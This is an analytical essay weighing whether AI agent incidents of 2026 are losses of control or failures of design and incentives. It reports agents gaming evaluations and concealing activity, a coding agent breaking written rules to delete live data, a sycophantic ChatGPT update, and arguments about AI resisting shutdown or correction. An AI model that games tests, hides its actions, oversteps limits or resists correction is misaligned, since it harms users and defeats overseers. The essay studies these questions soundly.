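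### Defects that search

An ordinary defect doesn't change while someone repairs it. Once Railway adds its confirmation step, for example, that gap is closed. But an agent keeps trying different routes until one works, so closing one may only send it to the next. Customers pay for this same persistence. The Indian Express reports that when some tasks in OpenAI's July tests proved effectively impossible, agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation, and some tried to interfere with the scoring or conceal part of their activity. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack that followed, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

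People who hold this position think an AI system could resist being repaired. If Bostrom is right that an agent has reason to protect its goals, then it has reason to avoid retraining that would correct them and to behave well during tests. Tests could then be less reliable than inspections of a mechanical part such as a bolt, which doesn't change when it is inspected. Researchers have used laboratory tests to look for blackmail and resistance to shutdown, which bear on whether present models do anything of this kind.

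With most products, better engineering means fewer failures. Bostrom expects greater capability to make this type of failure more likely, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which intermediate steps would help it. Thorstad argues that greater capability also makes models better at understanding what people want. He tested GPT-4o with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

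That is a good reply to the old picture of AI as a servant that takes orders too literally, but it is weak evidence about what agents do, as the broken rules at PocketOS showed. More capable agents probably misunderstand people less often, but also find more ways around whatever keeps them from finishing a task.

The case for loss of control also accounts for commercial incentives. MIRI says that AI companies are explicitly trying to build goal-oriented systems because they are economically useful, and that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. If so, a company can't easily sell a system that solves long-horizon problems without selling one that is goal-oriented. On this view, incentives explain why companies build such systems, but somebody still has to control them once they exist.

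### The charge of science fiction

Some critics think the whole position is fantasy. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that when someone asked the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she hadn't spent decades on research to discuss "the Cookie Monster not being real". The linguist Emily Bender, who has written with Gebru, argued in 2023 that talk of doom is also advertising, because software that could take over the world must be amazing.

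In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky himself mocked pulp science fiction magazines for showing bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would share the artist's tastes. Bostrom's version of the argument starts by rejecting such humanlike motives. An argument also isn't true or false because its conclusion resembles the plot of *R.U.R.*

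The objection is stronger against the way people describe the incidents. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher cited in The Indian Express, objects to "rogue", "deceptive" and "scheming" because they assume an intention. Writers who believe in the danger could drop those words without weakening their case.

The Nation grants that investors kept investing while AI executives talked of catastrophe for years, but doubts that the talk has been good advertising. It cites a Pew poll showing that the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Some of the loudest warnings have also come from people leaving AI companies, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. It is hard to see what Anthropic gained from that, though Coxon's sincerity is not evidence that he is right.

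### Where the forecasts begin

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is useful here because it breaks the argument into six premises, all about the period up to 2070. As Thorstad lists them, they are roughly these:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
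4. Some of the latter will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Companies already build agents and have strong reasons to, although Carlsmith means systems more powerful than those of 2022. Failures like the one at PocketOS give the third premise some support, but not yet for the kind of system he describes. Everything that has happened so far falls well short of what the fifth premise describes.

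Thorstad's main objection is that even if power is useful for most goals, an agent with several goals won't necessarily seek it regardless of the others, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe therefore has to explain why training would produce a system that gives so little weight to everything else. They usually answer that developers can't yet verify how much weight a model gives to anything, which is a reason to worry but doesn't show that training would produce such a system.

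The arrival of these systems is a forecast too. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, a hostile review, quotes the book's statement that superintelligent AI "will predictably be developed at some point" and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without discussion, that success at chess or protein structures will carry over to fields without clear data or goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, make a different complaint in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A prediction about machines that don't yet exist can't have much direct evidence behind it. That alone doesn't make it unreasonable, but it does mean that the probabilities attached to it are judgements rather than measurements. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't intervene soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads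 alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Thorstad names Yoshua Bengio among the AI pioneers with significant concerns about existential risk. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose February 2026 edition was more restrained than either forecast and found only early signs of the relevant capabilities.

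## The case for calling them failures of design and incentives

Much of the case for loss of control concerns systems that nobody has built yet. People who blame design and incentives look at the systems companies already run and ask why they behaved as they did. Their claims are about training, engineering and business, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. For example, a company could reward exactly the right behavior in training and still give its model a password it doesn't need. A laboratory with no competitors and nothing to sell could still reward the wrong behavior.

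### Systems do what their training rewarded

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the agent's reward in training. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

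This is the classic example of reward hacking. The researchers wanted one thing and rewarded another, which explains the boat's behavior without supposing that it rebelled. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also explains the July attack as an extended bout of reward hacking, in which the reward was for solving the questions in a hacking test. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still slip through.

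Training also provides some direct evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that during one training run its agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some of them earned positive rewards after doing so. The agent at PocketOS also turned to something it shouldn't have used when its credentials didn't work, though nothing public shows that Anthropic's training had rewarded Claude for similar behaviour.

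### A worked example

Training can favour cheating even when developers penalise it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a model can either attempt a programming task honestly or cheat by tampering with the test that checks its program. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p and earns a training reward of 1, while an honest failure earns 0. A cheat goes unnoticed with probability q and also earns 1. If the checker catches it, the model loses c. On average, honesty earns p and cheating earns q − (1 − q)c, so training favours the cheat when

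q − (1 − q)c > p

If p = 0.3, q = 0.9 and c = 1, cheating earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, while honest work earns 0.3. If the task is impossible, p = 0 and honest work earns nothing. The table adds an easy task for comparison. Its last two columns show how high the penalty or the detection rate would have to be for honesty and cheating to earn the same.

| Task | Honest attempt earns | Cheating earns | Break-even penalty, if q stays at 0.9 | Break-even share of cheats caught, if c stays at 1 |
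|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (p = 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 5% |
| Hard (p = 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 | 35% |
| Impossible (p = 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 9 | 50% |

A checker that catches one cheat in ten is good enough for the easy task but far too weak for the other two. This is relevant to the July tests because some of them were effectively impossible to complete as intended. Fortune reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were related to the hardest 22%. This fits the illustration, but it isn't strong evidence by itself because hard tasks also give agents more to discuss.

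An obvious remedy is to reward the model for admitting that it can't do a task. That reward would have to be more than 0.8 to make admission a better option than cheating. But an honest attempt at the hard task earns only 0.3, so training would also teach the model to give up on work it could sometimes do. Developers can avoid this only if they know which tasks are impossible or make cheating less rewarding.

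The illustration leaves out a lot. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that a model tries, so a cheat that never comes up in training has no effect, however high its reward would be. The model also doesn't have to do this calculation before it acts, and a habit it acquired in training can persist where its actions aren't scored, such as on a customer's servers.

Some writers attribute these failures to bad instructions alone. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that machines have instructions rather than intent, and that their mistakes come from coding errors or from missing rules about how to write the code. A technology-law scholar argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026) that nobody should be surprised when software without specified limits tries every option. These accounts fit Railway's missing confirmation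 step, but the agent at PocketOS was given written limits and broke them. Lewis is right that we needn't assume intent, but looking only at instructions leaves out training, which is a large part of why these systems don't always follow them.

### Safety outside the model

People decide where a model runs and what it can access, whatever training does to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only if one specifies how and where people will use it.

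Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals email people links to fraudulent pages. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and a link. The fraud is on the linked page, which is not part of the model's input, so preventing a model from writing phishing emails would require preventing it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely mainly on email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

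Their essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, and they say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. The PocketOS case shows why it still applies, since deleting a storage volume can be routine in a test environment and disastrous in production. But the agent had more context than a model that writes an email for a stranger, because it had Crane's written rules and could have asked him. A reply published that May, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right for PocketOS, where either kind of change would have saved the data.

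### Newport on letting language models plan

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* (2026), blames the summer's intrusions on the agent loop, a design in which ordinary software keeps carrying out a language model's suggestions, sometimes for days with nobody checking.

Newport objects that a language model learns to produce plausible text, and a plausible next step is not always an acceptable one. A junior engineer whose boss asks her to break into a test server understands that she is meant to test its security, so she wouldn't steal the answers instead. In a text about hacking, stealing the answers could plausibly come next. Developers try to correct this with further training, which Newport considers much too crude to instil human norms. He compares running these agents to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars,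 the fault lies with whoever attached a dangerous tool to an unpredictable animal.

The analogy is more accurate about responsibility than about behaviour. A dog with a weedwhacker damages whatever it runs past, but OpenAI's agents searched for information about how they were being graded on a test, as one would expect if training had rewarded high scores. Newport could answer that a prompt about passing a test could also have led to the search, and the incident alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

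He also points to powerful AI systems that cause no such trouble. His examples are Tesla's self-driving software, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and Meta's Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy about as well as advanced human players. He thinks these systems are safer because they create and evaluate plans by other methods.

AlphaFold is a poor comparison because it takes in a description of a protein, returns a structure, and can't send commands to anything. A language model that only returned text couldn't delete a database either. Cicero is closer because it uses a language model to write messages to other players, while a separate planning program chooses its moves. But it can only send messages and move pieces in a game. The separate planner also didn't make Cicero trustworthy. Researchers who later studied its games reported that it broke promises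 to other players, although Meta had tried to make it largely honest. A Tesla acts in the physical world, but its software can only drive the car.

These systems therefore differ from coding agents in both what they can do and how they plan, and their narrow range of actions could explain their record equally well. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to give a coding agent's tools to a planner that isn't a language model, and nobody seems to have one that can do a software engineer's work. Newport suspects that companies neglect the alternatives because they sell language models. One of his readers replied that Alphabet owns DeepMind, and that Elon Musk owns an AI company as well as Tesla, so both would have easy access to a better planner if one existed.

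Another reader asked whether Newport had simply described the paperclip maximiser. In that thought experiment, which Bostrom made famous, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. It never rebels, and neither does Minsky's machine for proving the Riemann hypothesis. People who fear losing control already assume that an AI could do harm while only pursuing its assigned objective, so showing that an agent did this doesn't answer them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, considers models "fundamentally misaligned" if they complete assigned tasks by early forms of instrumental convergence, the tendency to take steps that help with almost any goal. He welcomes outside controls only as an extra layer of defence.

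This reply refutes the suggestion that a system without an agenda of its own is nothing to fear, but not Newport's charge of negligence.

### Precautions that companies could have taken

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without anyone treating them as a separate species. They argue that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They describe a future in which a growing share of people's work is controlling AI systems.

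The incidents of 2026 made this view somewhat harder to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which distinguishes alignment from control. Alignment means changing the AI system itself so that it is less likely to take harmful actions, and control means limiting it from outside. They say known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment.

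Kapoor and Narayanan do not go as far as the security professionals who think OpenAI only needed to apply 30-year-old methods. They call for research into better methods, because agents keep getting more capable and the known ones may not be enough for long. They are more worried than they were in 2025, but they still find it telling that the agents' behaviour became public while it was far from causing serious harm.

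They also admit that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test their models. Their earlier optimism depended on companies using existing controls. If ordinary precautions would have worked and a leading company didn't take them, engineering alone can't explain the failure.

### Builders and the profit motive

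In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

Three days later, the DAIR Institute (2023) published a reply by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Their 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", had described language models as systems that reproduce likely patterns from their training data. They objected that the letter's language about "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and attributed agency to the wrong party. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. They called the race to build ever larger systems "a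 set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and denied that it was inevitable. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products generate. The harms that concerned them were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, most of which were not accidents.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Bender and her co-authors shared the letter's view that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions, and they supported its call for ways to tell synthetic media from real. Their dismissal of the danger as imaginary is less convincing now, since agents that can break into a company's servers are dangerous whether or not they have minds. But their claim about accountability doesn't depend on AI being weak. Salvaggio (2026) takes roughly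 this position in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. He warns fellow critics against relying on the claim that the technology doesn't work, because many users find that it does, and he wants safety frameworks to focus on design decisions rather than a model's intelligence.

Accidents are expensive, so companies have a financial reason to prevent them, but the usual argument is that competition weakens that reason. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. A company whose agent keeps stopping to ask for permission may lose customers to a rival whose agent doesn't.

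Narayanan and Kapoor described a related problem with testing in their 2024 essay. A developer that tries hard to turn its own model into a hacking tool might succeed and have no way to stop others from doing the same. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that people could use for attacks, so it is better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such tests.

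These arguments are about what companies have reason to do. Showing that a commercial reward contributed to a particular failure requires knowing what the company measured, what its staff warned about and how it made its decisions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders know an unusual amount about one such decision, because OpenAI published an account of it and employees talked to reporters. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring responses to exploit quirks in human evaluators instead of improving them for users, which makes it a form of reward hacking in which the checker is a person.

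In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

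*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the commercial side of the story. This New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested the best few on a small share of users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

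The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the warning is considerably clearer in the Times's account.

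OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-launch evaluations, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The trial on users couldn't make up for this because it measured thumbs-up, thumbs-down and users' preferences, much the same feedback that had pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the trial's good results and its testers' unease, and it later described its decision to follow the results as "the wrong call".

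The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the update could also validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

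OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said mainly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that explanation short on substance, but he likened OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of an outage. The comparison suits the design view because several changes interacted, the tests missed the result, and engineers undid it. There was little loss of control in the plain sense of the term, because the company could stop the behaviour within days once it decided to.

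When OpenAI withdrew the update, it went back only as far as GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, including GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot. The company rewarded the model for pleasing users and then chose among versions partly by whether users came back, so the training reward and the commercial incentive favored the same behavior. Commercial pressure also helped end the episode, since the loudest users hated HH, but it did less for users who liked the flattery. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and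 three died. HH ran for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and they don't establish what caused each crisis.

In a month-long trial of 981 people, part of an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, usage was a poor measure of whether ChatGPT was good for people.

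In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside psychiatrists who compared the two models found it safer, but some users said it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

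## The view that the two descriptions are compatible, and where they still differ

Safety engineers have spent decades studying accidents in aircraft and chemical plants where, as with the GPT-4o update, nobody intended the outcome. Some of them would call such an accident both a loss of control and a failure of design.

### Leveson's model of accidents

Engineers used to explain most accidents as chains of broken parts. Nancy Leveson, who works on software and safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this no longer suits systems in which people can die even when every part works as specified. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP, an accident is any unplanned and undesired loss, including a loss of money or information, and it happens because nobody successfully enforced a safety constraint, a limit on what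 the system may do. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which leaked poison gas in 1984, the constraint was that the chemical MIC must not come into contact with water.

Enforcement runs through a hierarchy in which legislatures pass laws, regulators turn them into standards, company managers turn the standards into policy, and engineers turn the policy into design requirements. At the bottom, operators and automatic controllers act on the physical process. Each level constrains the one below and needs feedback from it. Control fails when a level omits a necessary action, takes an unsafe one, acts too early or too late, or gives a sound command that the level below doesn't carry out.

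Any controller, whether a person or a program, also needs an accurate picture of the thing it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. The software on the Mars Polar Lander registered a landing while the spacecraft was still descending, and shut down the engines. During the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, operators relied on a signal that showed only that power had reached a valve, not that the valve had moved.

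At PocketOS, the constraint was that an agent working in the test environment must never delete live data. Crane's written rules forbade destructive commands, but neither the token's permissions nor Railway's software enforced the ban. Crane's process model was also wrong, because he didn't know the backups were on the same volume as the data. Four companies were involved in the set-up, and Leveson notes that accidents are common where responsibilities meet. She cites a steel plant where a signal between two departments stayed broken because each waited for the other to fix it.

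Leveson also distinguishes passive controls from active ones. A passive control works without anyone noticing the danger, as when opening the door to a high-power outlet breaks the circuit. An active control has to detect the danger, interpret it and respond before the loss occurs. A token that can't delete anything is a passive control, while a person watching the agent is an active one. At PocketOS, that person would have had nine seconds to notice the problem and respond.

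### The comparison with aviation

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the model to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They reason that if a system with controls starts operating outside its safety constraints, control has been lost. The loss of control is then an event caused by a flaw in the design or the organisation.

Counting every accident as a loss of control settles the disagreement over words, but it makes the term much broader than its ordinary meaning. The GPT-4o update would be a loss of control, although OpenAI could withdraw it as soon as it decided to. The term would also no longer distinguish an agent that breaks its instructions from a product that does what its owners chose and hurts people anyway.

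Aviation classifies a loss of control separately from its cause. *Loss of Control In-flight*, a page from the airlines' trade association, IATA, defines the category as accidents in which the crew "was unable to maintain control of the aircraft" and the deviation from the flight path was unrecoverable. The second condition makes the definition narrower than the ordinary meaning of "loss of control". The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, applies the label whether the crew, the weather or an equipment failure caused the event. IATA's list of causes includes engine failures, icing and stalls, which often act in combination. Classifying an accident as a loss of control therefore doesn't establish whether the pilot or the manufacturer was at fault.

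ICAO has separate accident categories for losing control of an aircraft in flight and for flying one into the ground while it is still under control. The PocketOS deletion looks more like the first, and the GPT-4o update more like the second. The comparison fails to capture one concern of people who fear losing control of AI, which is that an AI, unlike a stalling aircraft, may try another route when someone corrects it.

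### Perrow's normal accidents

Leveson assumes that somebody could have enforced the constraint. The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful. His theory, developed after Three Mile Island and set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), is that accidents in some systems are inevitable, and in that sense normal.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that two properties together make a system prone to accidents in which small failures combine and spread before anyone works out what is going on. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a change in one part rapidly affects others. Extra safety devices can make the problem worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed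 as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow's theory poses a problem for both sides of the AI dispute. Operators can lose control of a system that has no goals, and it may be that no designer could have foreseen it. He concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. The MIRI researchers reach a similar conclusion, that governments should stop the development of superintelligence, but they reason from the behaviour of capable agents rather than from complexity.

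The main objection is that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Dulac and colleagues agree that spare parts and backup devices add complexity, but argue that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. Nor do engineers have to predict every cause of an accident. Ships carry lifeboats although nobody can list all the ways a ship might sink. In their view, tight coupling is usually a choice, made to gain more functionality or efficiency. A coding agent that waits for approval before it deletes anything is more loosely coupled to the database, but slower.

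A different objection, made by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) in *Unsafe at any AUC*, is that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but didn't act on them for social, political or economic reasons. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. Perrow allowed for such cases. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the 1999 edition of his book contrasted Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl with normal accidents, because they involved serious failures of management and were not inevitable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes up the best-known explanation of *Challenger*, that an organisation which repeatedly breaks a safety rule without disaster comes to see breaking it as normal.

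Some researchers replied to Perrow by pointing to organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, concludes that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together work as an organisation of this kind. Dulac and colleagues doubt that the examples refute Perrow. Air traffic control, another common example, is safe largely because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. The staff of these organisations also know almost everything technical about what they are doing, whereas AI developers don't have that level of knowledge about their models.

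That ignorance is the best reason for applying Perrow's theory to AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that larger and more complex AI components make a system harder to understand and so lead to more normal accidents. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying the theory to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions involved. The PocketOS set-up was tightly coupled, since one call destroyed both the data and the backups. But it is harder to call the accident unforeseeable, because security engineers had warned for decades about credentials that grant too much access and about keeping backups beside the data they protect.

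### Systems safety applied to AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has done much to bring Leveson's ideas to AI. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway in 2016 while Autopilot was on. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. US investigators acknowledged human error but also found that the car's design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods, and that its software could not identify a truck crossing its path. Possible remedies include better vision software and limiting Autopilot to places where such errors can't kill anyone.

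His other main case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The system did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family and had no safeguard against one. Officials could have stopped using the system at any time, so it was not out of their control.

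Dobbe separates safety from reliability. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation can use them safely because pilots get updates and train for sudden changes. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, Dobbe (2025) objects to classing loss of control among malfunctions that cause "unintended harm", because developers can foresee a malfunction once they know it happens in use. He also thinks that nobody can rule out unsafe outputs at the level of the model, so either the surrounding system must tolerate them or people should reconsider using the model. He is close to Yudkowsky and Soares on how little developers can guarantee about a model, though he worries about a different kind of harm.

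Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use Leveson's methods and a related one to study an imaginary AI company based on real companies' public documents. The company's coding agent can change the company's own software. The researchers define loss of control as people being unable to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm, a stronger definition than the plain sense. The public documents describe technical defences in some detail but are vague about who is in charge. They identify who can expand a model's deployment, but not who can cut it back or pause it. The companies may have such people without saying so. The researchers also question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with an agent. An agent could carry out 200 deletions in that time, one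 after another, if each took as long as the one at PocketOS.

Tests of the model alone would miss all of this, but Carlucci and colleagues present their methods as a complement to such tests.

### Russell's argument about fixed objectives

The computer scientist Stuart Russell connects the two descriptions more directly, arguing that a design mistake would cause people to lose control. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. A passage quoted by AI and Faith says this works only if the objective is certain to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. Russell expects neither condition to hold as AI becomes more powerful.

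His best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. The LessWrong post *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* retells his argument that the robot can't complete its task if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one would disable its off switch. This is instrumental convergence again, but Russell traces the danger to the people who gave the robot a fixed objective.

Russell would build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would be uncertain what those preferences are and would learn about them from human behaviour. Russell calls this uncertainty central to keeping control. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a machine could delete a file that looks unused. There is an 80% chance that the owner wants the file deleted, in which case deleting it is worth 10, and a 20% chance that the owner needs it, in which case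 deleting it is worth −20.

- If the machine deletes the file without asking, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it lets the owner decide, and the owner always decides correctly, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner blocks the harmful deletion.
- If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, the average is 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. This is still better than 4 as long as e is below 1/3.

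Now suppose the machine's fixed objective values the deletion at 10, with no uncertainty. Letting the owner decide can then only lower its expected score, from 10 to 10(1 − e) if it expects the owner to block the deletion with probability e. This machine therefore has a reason to avoid correction, unlike the uncertain machine, which has a reason to accept it.

The illustration assumes that the owner understands the choice and has time to make it. The larger problem is that developers train a language model instead of writing an objective into it, so they can't install Russell's uncertainty directly. Training would have to produce it, and someone would have to check that it had. Still, his argument shows that a person can consistently fear a permanent loss of control and blame design for it.

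### What the reconciliation leaves open

Leveson's model is useful to investigators because it makes them look beyond the last thing that went wrong. But it can't settle the dispute, because any harm an AI agent causes can be described afterwards as the result of a constraint that nobody enforced. The model also gives no way to tell whether better enforcement would keep working as agents improve. Barrett and colleagues leave alignment outside their framework and call it an open question whether the framework could be applied to superintelligence.

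Some people on both sides resist combining the two descriptions. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" because they think it draws attention away from the organisations that build and use these systems. People who fear power-seeking agents object for a different reason. Leveson's model allows for human operators who ignore their instructions, but managers know roughly what their workers want and how fast they can act, and they know much less about an AI agent.

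Four questions remain that evidence could help to answer. The predictions below follow from each side's arguments, although individual writers might dispute the details.

| Question | Prediction if loss of control is the better guide | Prediction if design and incentives are the better guide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour persist when instructions are clear? | Yes, wherever a forbidden step helps to finish the task | Seldom, unless training rewarded it |
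| Does changing the training remove it reliably? | No, it returns in unfamiliar situations or outside tests | Yes, once developers find and correct what they rewarded |
| Would ordinary safeguards have prevented it? | Often today, but less often as agents become more capable | Nearly always, if companies use and update them |
| What share of failures does each account cover? | A small share so far, but potentially the worst | Nearly all, including harm from systems that did as they were told |

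Researchers can test the effect of clear instructions by running the same task many times with and without an explicit prohibition. If the prohibited behaviour persists, bad instructions alone can't explain it. Bad training still could, since a habit of finishing tasks by any means could come from reward hacking. The PocketOS agent broke clear rules, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

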